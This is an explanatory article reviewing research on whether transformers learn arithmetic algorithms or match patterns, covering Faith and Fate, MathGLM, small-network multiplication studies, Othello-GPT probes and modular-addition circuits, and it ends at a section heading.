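Dziri and colleagues represent a calculation as a graph. Each value that long multiplication produces is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. Each node is placed one layer after the latest of those values. The permitted operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a result, taking the carry, and joining digits together. The table works through 49 × 27 this way.

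| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 9, 2, 7 | the digits of 49 and 27 |
| 1 | 63, 28, 18, 8 | 7 × 9, 7 × 4, 2 × 9, 2 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6, 8 and 1 | last digit and carry of 63, and of 18 |
| 3 | 34, 9 | 28 + 6, 8 + 1 |
| 4 | 343, 98 | joining 34 and 3, and 9 and 8 |
| 5 | 1,323 | 343 + 980 |

The depth of a graph is its highest layer number, here 5, and measures the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. To get the width, Dziri and colleagues find the length of the shortest route from each value back to an original digit, then take the most common length. Here that is 2, which six values share. They meant width to reflect how many intermediate results a solver has to keep track of at once, so the count of six is arguably more informative than the length of 2. They also divide the number of nodes by the depth to get what they call average parallelism,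 here 17 / 5 = 3.4.

The part of the table that leads to 343 is also the complete graph for 49 × 7. A model trained on 49 × 7 could reproduce that part without calculating it, which is called subgraph matching. "Linearized" means that the graph is written out as text, with each value after the ones it depends on. In the experiments' written solution of 35 × 90, for example, one step multiplies 9 by 5, writes down the 5 of 45 and carries the 4. A solution like this takes about 250 tokens, while a question with a direct answer takes about 20.

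The group studied two other tasks in the same way. One was a logic puzzle about which person lives in which house. The other was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum was as high as possible and no two were next to each other in the list.

### Accuracy by size

When GPT-4 answered directly in early 2023, it multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit numbers was 4%, according to Dziri (2023), a summary also titled *Faith and fate*. Solved examples in the prompt hardly helped if they gave only the answers. Examples with every step written out raised GPT-4's accuracy to 92% on three-digit numbers, but it was still close to zero on the largest problems, which multiplied two five-digit numbers.

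The exact figures depend on the test. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports 30.3% accuracy for GPT-4 on three-digit multiplication, where McCoy and colleagues had found 46%. Yang and colleagues measured 0% on five-digit multiplication, so there is little doubt that accuracy falls as the numbers get longer.

Occasional slips at a constant rate would not produce such a steep fall. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. The carrying and adding grow roughly in proportion. If GPT-4's 92% accuracy on three-digit numbers reflected independent slips, its accuracy with written steps on five-digit numbers should have been about 0.92^(25/9), or 79%. Either its slips became much more frequent in long calculations, or something other than slips was going wrong.

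### Training GPT-3 to multiply

GPT-4 might have failed because its training data contained too few multiplications. To test this, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 by continuing its training on multiplication problems. They generated all 1.8 million problems for a range of sizes that included three digits by three and four digits by two. They held back a fifth of the problems for validation and testing and trained on the rest. GPT-3 became almost perfect on held-back problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

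Training on written steps, with examples of up to three digits by two, gave the same result. Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, reads the paper's chart as showing accuracies of 92% to 100% for sizes within that range and much lower accuracies for three digits by three and above. On the list task, GPT-3 trained on lists of up to five numbers failed on lists of six to ten.

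The good scores inside the range are evidence that GPT-3 was not recalling stored answers, because it had not trained on those particular problems. But it had trained on most of the neighbouring problems, so it could have pieced the answers together from those. The failure outside the range is much better evidence that it had not learned the general rule. A system that multiplies three-digit numbers almost perfectly and makes errors at a constant rate should do nearly as well when one of the numbers gains a digit. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng points out in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that a high school student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten.

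Dziri and colleagues first tried one of two remedies, which was to keep training long after accuracy had levelled off, because small networks sometimes begin to generalise very late (an effect called grokking). They spent $50,000 on 420,000 training steps with direct answers and $40,000 on 30,000 steps with written solutions, and saw no improvement on larger problems. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Faith and Fate* doubted that this was long enough. GPT-3 went through its examples at most 60 times, whereas the networks in the original work on grokking went through theirs thousands of times. However, the longer of the two runs had more training steps than the original work.

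The other remedy dealt with tokens. They trained GPT2-XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits, giving each digit its own token. It failed even on three-digit numbers, which were well within its training range. This result is hard to interpret, because a failure inside the range can't be a failure to generalise to longer numbers. It may have more to do with how they trained the model than with what transformers can learn, since later researchers took a network from under 1% to 100% on multiplication by changing the training method, according to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*

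### The evidence for matching

To test the matching hypothesis directly, Dziri and colleagues took each value in the models' written solutions and counted how often the whole piece of graph leading up to it occurred in the training data. Pieces from solutions with a correct final answer occurred there significantly more often than pieces from solutions with a wrong one. The same was true of the list task.

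"Faith and Fate" acknowledges that the link between correct answers and steps seen in training is a correlation. The count is also biased, because it uses the graph as the model wrote it, mistakes included, while the training data contains only correct steps. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 56, neither that step nor anything calculated from it can match the training data. Wrong solutions would therefore contain fewer matches even if the model's errors were random. The comparison may still reflect some real matching, but it would be more convincing if it used the correct graph for every problem.

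Their next piece of evidence concerns digits that a model can guess. They measured how much a few input digits reveal about a digit of the answer:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty once the input digits X are known. The result is 1 if the inputs determine the digit and 0 if they give no information about it. For three-digit numbers, the last digits of the two inputs determine the last digit of the product, so the value is 1. The first digits of the inputs give a value of 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but only 0.09 for the second. The middle digits of the product depend on many input digits at once.

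The models' partial successes followed this pattern. Even when the answer as a whole was wrong, they often got its first and last digits, length and number of trailing zeros right. The blog post *Why Can't Little Chatty Do Math* (February 2023) describes a typical case, in which ChatGPT's answer for an 18-digit product had the right length and the right digits at both ends but was far from the true value.

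Long multiplication also finds the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two inputs, so getting it right does not indicate a shortcut. The first digit is better evidence, because a model that answers directly has to write it first and so probably estimates it from the leading digits of the inputs. Dziri and colleagues found the same pattern when the models wrote out their steps. In a summary, Dziri adds that people use such shortcuts all the time but can tell when one is appropriate.

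Dziri and colleagues also sorted every value in the written solutions into four classes. A value is *fully correct* if it and everything before it are right. In the example of 49 × 27, suppose the model writes 7 × 9 = 56. This is a *local error*, because the inputs are right but the step is wrong. If the model then carries the 5 and writes 28 + 5 = 33, the 33 is a *propagation error*, because the addition is right but one of its inputs is wrong. If it then writes 343 for the row, that is a *restoration error*, because 343 is the correct value but does not follow from the working.

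Nearly all values in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in deeper layers, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The group concluded that the models had memorised single steps but failed "to plan and compose several of these steps". The reader on LessWrong objected that a propagation error is a correct step applied to a wrong number, and that a model has planned the calculation if it writes the right kind of step in the right order. On this view, the problem was local errors, and GPT-4 would have multiplied well without them. The objection seems right about this classification, which does not measure planning.

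Restoration errors are harder to explain if the model follows its own working. The written steps used to train GPT-3 included no four-digit by two-digit products. When it got such a product right, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so the final answer must have come at least partly from somewhere else. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the original training text contained many of these products with their answers. That is possible for some of them, but there are 810,000 products of this size, and Brown and colleagues had found fewer than 1% of their three-digit additions in GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 may instead have calculated part of the answer directly and made little use of the written steps.

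Gallagher finds subgraph matching helpful as an intuition but doubts that it is a general limitation of transformers. Researchers later got transformers to add numbers far longer than those in training by changing how the network marks each digit's position. The same change helped much less with multiplication, and subgraph matching does not explain the difference.

### Why errors should compound

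*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that accuracy must collapse on long problems. Suppose a calculation applies the same step n times, each time to the previous result. Let ε be the chance of getting a step wrong when its input is right, and let c be the highest chance of landing on the right value by luck when the input is wrong. The chance sₙ that the result is right after n steps then satisfies

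sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

and as n grows, the upper limit on accuracy falls exponentially to c / (c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, for example, accuracy can be at most 78% after 25 steps and 39% after 100, and in the long run it cannot stay above about 9%.

A second result covers width, the number of separate parts in a problem, such as the rows of a long multiplication. If each of n parts goes wrong independently with probability ε, all of them are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The final answer is also right in the rare cases where wrong parts happen to combine into the correct total. So a model that adds up the rows perfectly, but has a fixed chance of getting each row wrong, will almost never be right once there are enough rows.

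These results assume that the error rate does not shrink as training improves or as the model checks its work, that errors in separate parts are independent, and that recovery from a mistake is rare. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes has a much higher c. The theorems also don't establish how many steps it takes for failure to become likely. If ε is one in a million, a calculation of 10,000 steps still succeeds 99% of the time.

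As Dziri and colleagues note, the proofs are not specific to transformers. They would apply equally to a clerk with pencil and paper who never checks their work. More importantly, the proofs assume a system that follows the right procedure and occasionally makes a mistake, so they don't support the claim that the model only matches patterns.

Dziri and colleagues wrote only that transformers "may" have fundamental weaknesses, and they invited groups with more money to test this further. Others put it more strongly. One commenter on LessWrong thought the paper vindicated sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, and Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) presented results on such tasks as suggesting a hard limit. Later models can multiply much larger numbers. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 updated in June 2026, three models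 got every product right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers.

### Marcus and the calculator

In October 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a general conclusion from a similar curve. Someone had told him that transformers can multiply and sent him the paper by Yang and colleagues, which describes a model called MathGLM. Yang and colleagues trained its largest version, which has 2 billion parameters, from scratch on 50 million generated calculations, with one token per digit. The training data broke long expressions into single operations but gave each result directly, without showing any carries. On a test of mixed expressions, MathGLM scored 93% and GPT-4 scored 19%.

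Most of the training numbers had at most five digits. To extend the range, the group added 50,000 calculations with numbers of 5 to 12 digits and trained the model a little further. Its accuracy was then 85% for five digits, 66% for ten and 41% for twelve.

In *Math is hard*, Marcus compared these figures with those of a pocket calculator, which would score 100% at every length. He argued that MathGLM was "generalizing by similarity", since it did better on problems in or near its training set, and concluded: "The LLM never induces such an algorithm." He compared this with his work with Steven Pinker in the early 1990s. They had argued that children learn irregular past tenses partly by similarity, but learn regular ones through an abstract rule that the neural networks of the time could not acquire.

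The 85% score came from a test that mixed several operations, though Marcus described it as a score for five-digit multiplication. Yang and colleagues also tested multiplication alone. The last column of the table below gives the error rate per product of two digits that would produce the larger model's score if errors were independent.

| Digits in each number | GPT-4 | MathGLM, 10 million parameters | MathGLM, 2 billion parameters | Implied error per digit product |
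|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 85.8% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 0.19% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 79.7% | 94.9% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 41.6% | 89.9% | 0.43% |

A system can learn an algorithm for multiplication and still make occasional mistakes when running it, so a score of 90% is compatible with having learned one. The calculator argument works only if any system that has learned multiplication gets every product right.

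MathGLM's scores are also compatible with Marcus's explanation. The implied error rate rises with the length of the numbers, so a constant error rate doesn't fit these scores either. Longer numbers were rarer in the training data, as Marcus says, but they also require more work in the same number of passes through the network. Both explanations predict that the error rate rises with length, so we can't use these scores to choose between them.

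The wrong answers are more informative. Yang and colleagues list a few of MathGLM's mistakes, including four in multiplication. For 3,626 × 8,919, it wrote 32,330,294 instead of 32,340,294. In three of the four wrong products, only one digit is wrong, and it is off by one. A system that estimated products from similar ones in its training data should get several of the middle digits wrong, as ChatGPT did. A single wrong digit looks more like a mishandled carry in an otherwise correct calculation. Four examples chosen by the model's developers are weak evidence, but they suggest that MathGLM had learned something close to a procedure for numbers of the sizes it was trained on. Marcus's argument is stronger for longer numbers, and the sudden failure of fine-tuned GPT-3 just outside its training range supports it better than MathGLM's gradual decline does.

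The calculator standard gives absurd results when applied to people. Hardly anyone can multiply two five-digit numbers in their head, but we still say that adults who learned long multiplication at school know how to multiply. MathGLM's multiplication was closer to mental arithmetic than to work on paper, because it wrote each product from the leading digit without writing out intermediate steps.

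Readers discussing a later post by Marcus had the same argument. Some critics had pointed out that they couldn't do such sums in their heads either. One reader replied that a language model doesn't have to, because it can write out its steps as people do with pen and paper. The LessWrong reader who had defended GPT-4's ability to plan would have excused some mistakes on five-digit products, but was surprised that it got every one wrong even with the method written out for it, since most educated people would get at least some right.

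## Small networks trained to multiply and add

OpenAI has never released GPT-4's training text, so nobody outside the company can check which multiplications it contains. Other researchers instead train small networks from scratch on problems they generate themselves, so they know every problem in the training data and can test the networks on new ones.

A very small network also has little room to store answers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Microsoft Research, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644, and other people have since built far smaller ones. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 1,644 parameters could store fewer than 200 ten-digit sums.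 The test consists of 10,000 sums held back from training, so the network has to calculate the answers.

Networks may learn a rule even when they have room to memorise. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in tables that score how well two DNA sequences match. Each answer also included four random bits, which the networks could only memorise. With enough training examples, the networks got all 36 numbers in the table right before they got the random bits right.

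### The same network trained in two ways

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first so that the network could produce the answer in the order carries arise. They trained it on 80,800 problems, about 0.1% of the 81 million possible, and tested it on 1,000 others.

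One version of the network, trained only on problems and answers, got about 81% of individual digits right, but it got the whole answer right only about 1% of the time, even after 60 passes through the data. A network with 12 layers did no better.

The other version started with examples that included the full working, with a row for each digit of the second number and running totals of the rows. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted another eight tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. This method is called implicit chain of thought. After 13 passes, the network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

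Both versions had the same layers and saw the same problems, so the first version cannot have failed because the network was too small. The test problems were not in the training data, so the second version cannot have recalled its answers. It is also unlikely to have pieced them together from similar problems. If the training problems were a random sample, only about 7% of the test problems differed from a training problem by a single digit. Fine-tuned GPT-3, by contrast, had trained on most of the problems that were one digit away from its test problems.

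### What the successful network does

Number the digits of the factors *a* and *b* from the right, starting at 0. Digit *k* of the product then depends on a running total

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of tₖ is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry into the next column. In 8,331 × 5,015, the tens column is 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, so the network should write 6 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 18, and the carry makes it 19, so the next digit is 9.

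Bai and colleagues traced how the successful network collects these products. In the first layer, each attention head reads just two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product in the network's internal state at the current position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, attention heads in the second layer read from the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit of 8,331 × 5,015, they read from the position of the 5 in 5,015, which holds 3 × 5, the position of the 0, which holds 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, and the position of the units digit of the answer, which holds the two products for the tens column.

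The network represents each digit by its place on waves that repeat every ten, five and two digits. The wave with period two separates odd digits from even ones, and the waves with period five arrange each group of five in a pentagon. The ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism when plotted in three dimensions. Waves suit this task because they repeat, as the last digit does when one counts upwards. An attention head that attends to two digits produces a weighted sum of their representations. This sum identifies the pair, so later parts of the network can work out the product from it.

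As a check, Bai and colleagues tried to read tₖ from each network's internal state with a simple linear formula. This worked much better for the successful network than for the other one. They describe their account as partial. All their test problems multiplied four-digit numbers, and the network may well be unable to multiply five-digit ones.

### Why ordinary training got stuck

The network trained only on answers quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between, which depend on many products of individual digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, meaning parameter settings that no small change improves, although much better settings exist.

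If the missing ingredient was the running total, then teaching the network to compute it should help. They attached a small linear predictor to the attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output tₖ at each digit of the answer. The training procedure then minimised the sum

L = L(next token) + λ × L(running total)

where λ sets the weight of the added objective. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. But the added objective gives a lot away, because only someone who already knows how to multiply can supply the running totals. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, it's also specific to this task.

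With ordinary training, the smallest version of MathGLM learned to get most four-digit products right without written carries, though it trained on far more calculations, many of them easier. The 1% score therefore applies to a particular combination of network, data and format, not to ordinary training in general.

### A different layout

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication combines distant digits only because the numbers are written in a line and processed with a transformer. A child doing long multiplication on paper works only with neighbouring digits. Wei therefore rejects the idea that the distance between digits makes multiplication hard.

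Wei's alternative lays out two binary numbers as a grid, in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* contains aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step, every value outside the leftmost column moves one column to the left and one row down. Each cell in the leftmost column divides its value by two, keeps the remainder, and passes the whole-number quotient to the cell below. The table shows the leftmost column during the calculation of 5 × 7.

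| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights | Sixteens | Thirty-twos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to carry out single steps of this procedure. It takes a cell and its eight neighbours as input, and the same network updates every cell of the grid. The training numbers had two to six bits, and training took 15 seconds. The network then correctly multiplied every test pair at all lengths up to 4,096 bits (over 1,200 decimal digits). Rounding every cell to a whole number after each step prevented small errors from building up.

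This is good evidence that a neural network can learn an exact rule from short examples, but the network had less to learn than Bai and colleagues' network did. The starting grid already contained all the products of single digits. The training data gave the correct next state for every step, and an extra input marked each value as odd or even, which is half of the carrying rule. The network still had to learn how to shift values and pass on carries.

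Transformers failed on the same grid. They learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when they had to apply many steps in a row to numbers longer than those in training, their accuracy fell to zero. Wei takes this to mean that layout and architecture have to match. If so, the two papers hardly conflict. Bai and colleagues explain why a transformer gets stuck on numbers written in a line, and Wei shows that a different system with a different layout doesn't. The highest bit of a product still depends on the lowest bits of the factors, but in Wei's system that information can travel from cell to cell over thousands of steps, while a transformer that answers directly has only its fixed number of layers.

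Layout can matter a great deal for transformers too. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer to write the product of two four-digit numbers directly, leading digit first. It got 1% right. When they trained it with a space between the digits, it got between 78% and 89% right across three runs. A transformer predicts each token from the position of the token before it, so without spaces the same position has to represent one digit and compute the next. A space has no value to represent, which may leave its position free for the calculation. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

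They also found the carry inside the network. At the space before each digit, the internal state lies on a ring, and its angle corresponds to the carry into that column. They copied this state from one problem into another with a different carry and, in nearly all cases, the same column sum. For one of the middle columns, the network then wrote the digit implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases. The network's remaining errors were almost always off by one, like most of the wrong products that Yang and colleagues list for MathGLM. This supports the view that those errors are slips in a real calculation.

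### Longer numbers than in training

A network can be trained on every step of addition and still fail when the numbers are written with more digits. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which include all 200 cases that school addition requires. The transformer got 92% of them right in the usual format, such as 49+07=056. It got only 0.08% right when Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, which changes the position of the digits but none of the carries.

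Adding the longer format to the training data raised accuracy on that format to 44%, but the network still solved almost no sums of real three-digit numbers. One reason was that it treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign that the tens had produced a carry. This is always correct for numbers below 100, but not for larger ones. The network had learned this rule instead of the general one, which also fitted the training data.

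*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) reports an equally abrupt failure in a network that wrote out its steps. The network got 510 of 514 sums of numbers with up to three digits right, and none of 486 sums of four-digit numbers. The tokenizer may be part of the cause. It turns many three-digit numbers into a single token but splits four-digit numbers irregularly. The written steps also added hundreds, tens and ones separately, so a four-digit sum needed a line for thousands, which the network had never seen. Kasliwal trained each version of the network only once.

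The same network's multiplications failed when it added up the partial products. For 983 × 43 it wrote all six partial products correctly (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add them all at once. Kasliwal suggests having it add them two at a time, which it could already do, but has not tested this.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, traced much of the difficulty with longer sums to aligning the digits. A transformer receives a marker for each token's position, but standard markers don't indicate whether a digit stands for ones or thousands. McLeish and colleagues wrote the ones digit first and marked each digit's place within its own number, so that digits in the same column got the same marker. During training they started the count at a random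 point between 1 and 100, so training covered markers far beyond the twentieth even though no training number had more than 20 digits.

This gave an accuracy of 92.9% on sums with longer numbers, up to 100 digits, with a standard design, and 99.1% with one that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. The network could add numbers six times as long as those it was trained on, compared with about 2.5 times in earlier work. Multiplication improved much less. Accuracy was nearly perfect for numbers of up to 15 digits, but those were the longest in the training data.

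A transformer can also reach 100 digits without special markers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained one on sums of up to 16 digits, again with the units first. They had it answer 50,000 sums one digit longer, added those answers to its training data, trained it further and repeated the process. Accuracy was still nearly perfect at 100 digits, although the only answers it had trained on for sums longer than 16 digits were its own. For multiplication, its mistakes spoiled the training data unless Lee and colleagues filtered its answers, for example by keeping only those that a majority of models agreed on.

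### What success on longer numbers shows

If a network trained only on sums of at most 20 digits can add 100-digit numbers, it cannot be recalling the answers or adjusting remembered answers to similar problems. It may still be combining small pieces, such as the sums of single digits, but it must have a rule for combining them that works on much longer numbers than those in its training data. The recombination claim is then false for that network on addition, unless "recombination" includes carrying out an algorithm.

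A network can score highly on random sums with a rule that is not exactly right. A shortcut that works out carries from only the previous column gets few long sums right, but one that uses the previous four columns would fail on only about 96 × 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.4% of random 100-digit sums, so it would score about 99.6%, higher than McLeish and colleagues' best network.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded every move and every symbol written in sums of up to three digits and products of up to five. In tests, the networks then added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers without error. The researchers also extracted a finite set of rules from the trained networks and proved them equivalent to the school algorithms for numbers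 of any length. For the networks themselves, the proof needs further assumptions, which the researchers checked by experiment. These networks are not transformers. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, had obtained a similar result with language models of another design, which generalized from five-digit to 1,000-digit addition when they could use an external memory.

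Failure on longer numbers is harder to interpret. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier paper by Wei, takes the strict view that a model which sometimes gets sums wrong is "completely failing to understand addition". But an electronic circuit built to multiply four-digit numbers can't take five-digit ones either, even though it calculates its answers rather than memorising them. Bai and colleagues' network seems to calculate in a similar way, using a learned procedure that may be tied to particular digit positions.

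### From small networks to large models

The successes above do not show that a chatbot adds in the same way. Chatbots usually receive numbers with the leading digit first, in tokens of up to three digits, without spaces between digits or special markers. McLeish and colleagues showed that their markers can be combined with the kinds that general models use, but they did not test tasks in ordinary language. Lee and colleagues think such changes are often incompatible with how companies train large models. The training data also differ. A network trained only on multiplication can reduce its errors only by getting better at multiplying, whereas long products make up very little of what a general model is trained to predict.

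The failures of small networks don't automatically carry over to large models either, because large models go through further stages of training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to determine whether a list of 50 bits contains an even or odd number of ones, a task that is very hard to learn from answers alone. A quarter of the examples included written steps. After millions of examples, the network still did no better than guessing when it gave its most probable response. It had learned to solve the problem with written steps, but it usually copied the more common short format and guessed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made it write out the steps, and its accuracy quickly rose to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same behaviour in transformers trained to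 multiply.

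## What happens inside a model when it adds

Experiments on small networks can't settle how a large model adds, so researchers also look inside large models. They can record every number a network computes and change any of them, which gives them an advantage over people who study brains.

While a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token. Unlike the parameters, activations depend on the input. To read information from them, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that takes the activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as the answer to a sum. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information. But the network may never use it, and a powerful probe may be computing the answer itself.

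Researchers test their explanation of a computation by changing activations partway through, letting the network finish, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They may switch off a component (ablation), give it the activations it had for a different input (activation patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering).

### A network trained on Othello moves

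*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both approaches on a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The list of moves doesn't record these changes, so anyone working from it has to keep track of the board to know which moves are legal.

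The network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each square, and gave it no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained another copy without the games that open on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on sequences it had not seen was still only 0.02%, so memorised games don't explain the result.

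A probe could tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe for this, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a simple linear formula is over 99% accurate if it labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear formula can compute very little by itself, so this is better evidence that the network computes the board.

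Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions then contained an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well for boards that can't arise in any legal game, and the network can't have learned the legal moves on those boards from its training data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found evidence that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, represent the board.

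Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Othello-GPT is a counterexample if the "world" can be a game board. But a list of legal moves completely determines the board, while ordinary text leaves out most of what it describes. The result also has little bearing on the claim about meaning, since nobody is using the moves to communicate.

### How much of the board the network uses

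A network might use the board to predict moves and still be unable to use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Othello networks further on small invented tasks whose right answers depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that had never seen Othello before these tasks scored 0.71. Earlier training on Othello lowered the score on a second measure, giving different answers for different boards, from 0.84 to 0.62.

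Vafa and colleagues also trained a network of another design, called Mamba, to output the whole board. It often got discs wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered just enough of the board to predict moves. Their network for planetary orbits was similarly limited. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but after further training to predict gravitational forces, its output fitted a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

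These results don't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT, because those interventions concern only move prediction. They are a serious objection to the idea that the network has a general-purpose model of the game. They do less to support the recombination claim, because even "enough of the board" depends on disc colours, which the training text never mentions.

The network also seems to work out the board using many local rules that are usually but not always correct, which the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are both occupied. Later layers correct this rule's mistakes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had already found that, late in the game, the network often works out the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Replaying the game move by move would take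 up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers.

### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how a small transformer does modular addition. People add this way on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 30 came to 17 (130 − 113). Each number was a single token, so the network had no digits to carry. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

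The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It uses five circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. On circle *k*, each step turns by an angle wₖ = 2πk/113, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network combines the angles of *a* and *b* through school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

together with the matching formula for the sine. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of approximately

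score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so only the correct answer gets the maximum on all the circles.

For the sum 100 + 30, on the circle with *k* = 14, the number 100 is 44/113 of the way round and 30 is 81/113. They add up to 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. The number 17 is at exactly that point, but 25 is right next to it, at 11/113. The other circles separate 17 from 25.

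| Circle (*k*) | Cosine for 17 | Cosine for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total, with equal weights | 5 | 1.395 |

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them.

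In its first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation mechanism but still answered new pairs poorly. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after a penalty on large parameters had removed the memorised answers. Dziri and colleagues had hoped for this late improvement, called grokking, when they kept training GPT-3 on multiplication. The recombination claim would have been right about this network early in training but wrong later, even though it answered the training pairs perfectly at both stages.

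The random parameters at the start of training determine which frequencies a network ends up with, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). A chatbot therefore might not use the rotation method.

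### Numbers on a helix

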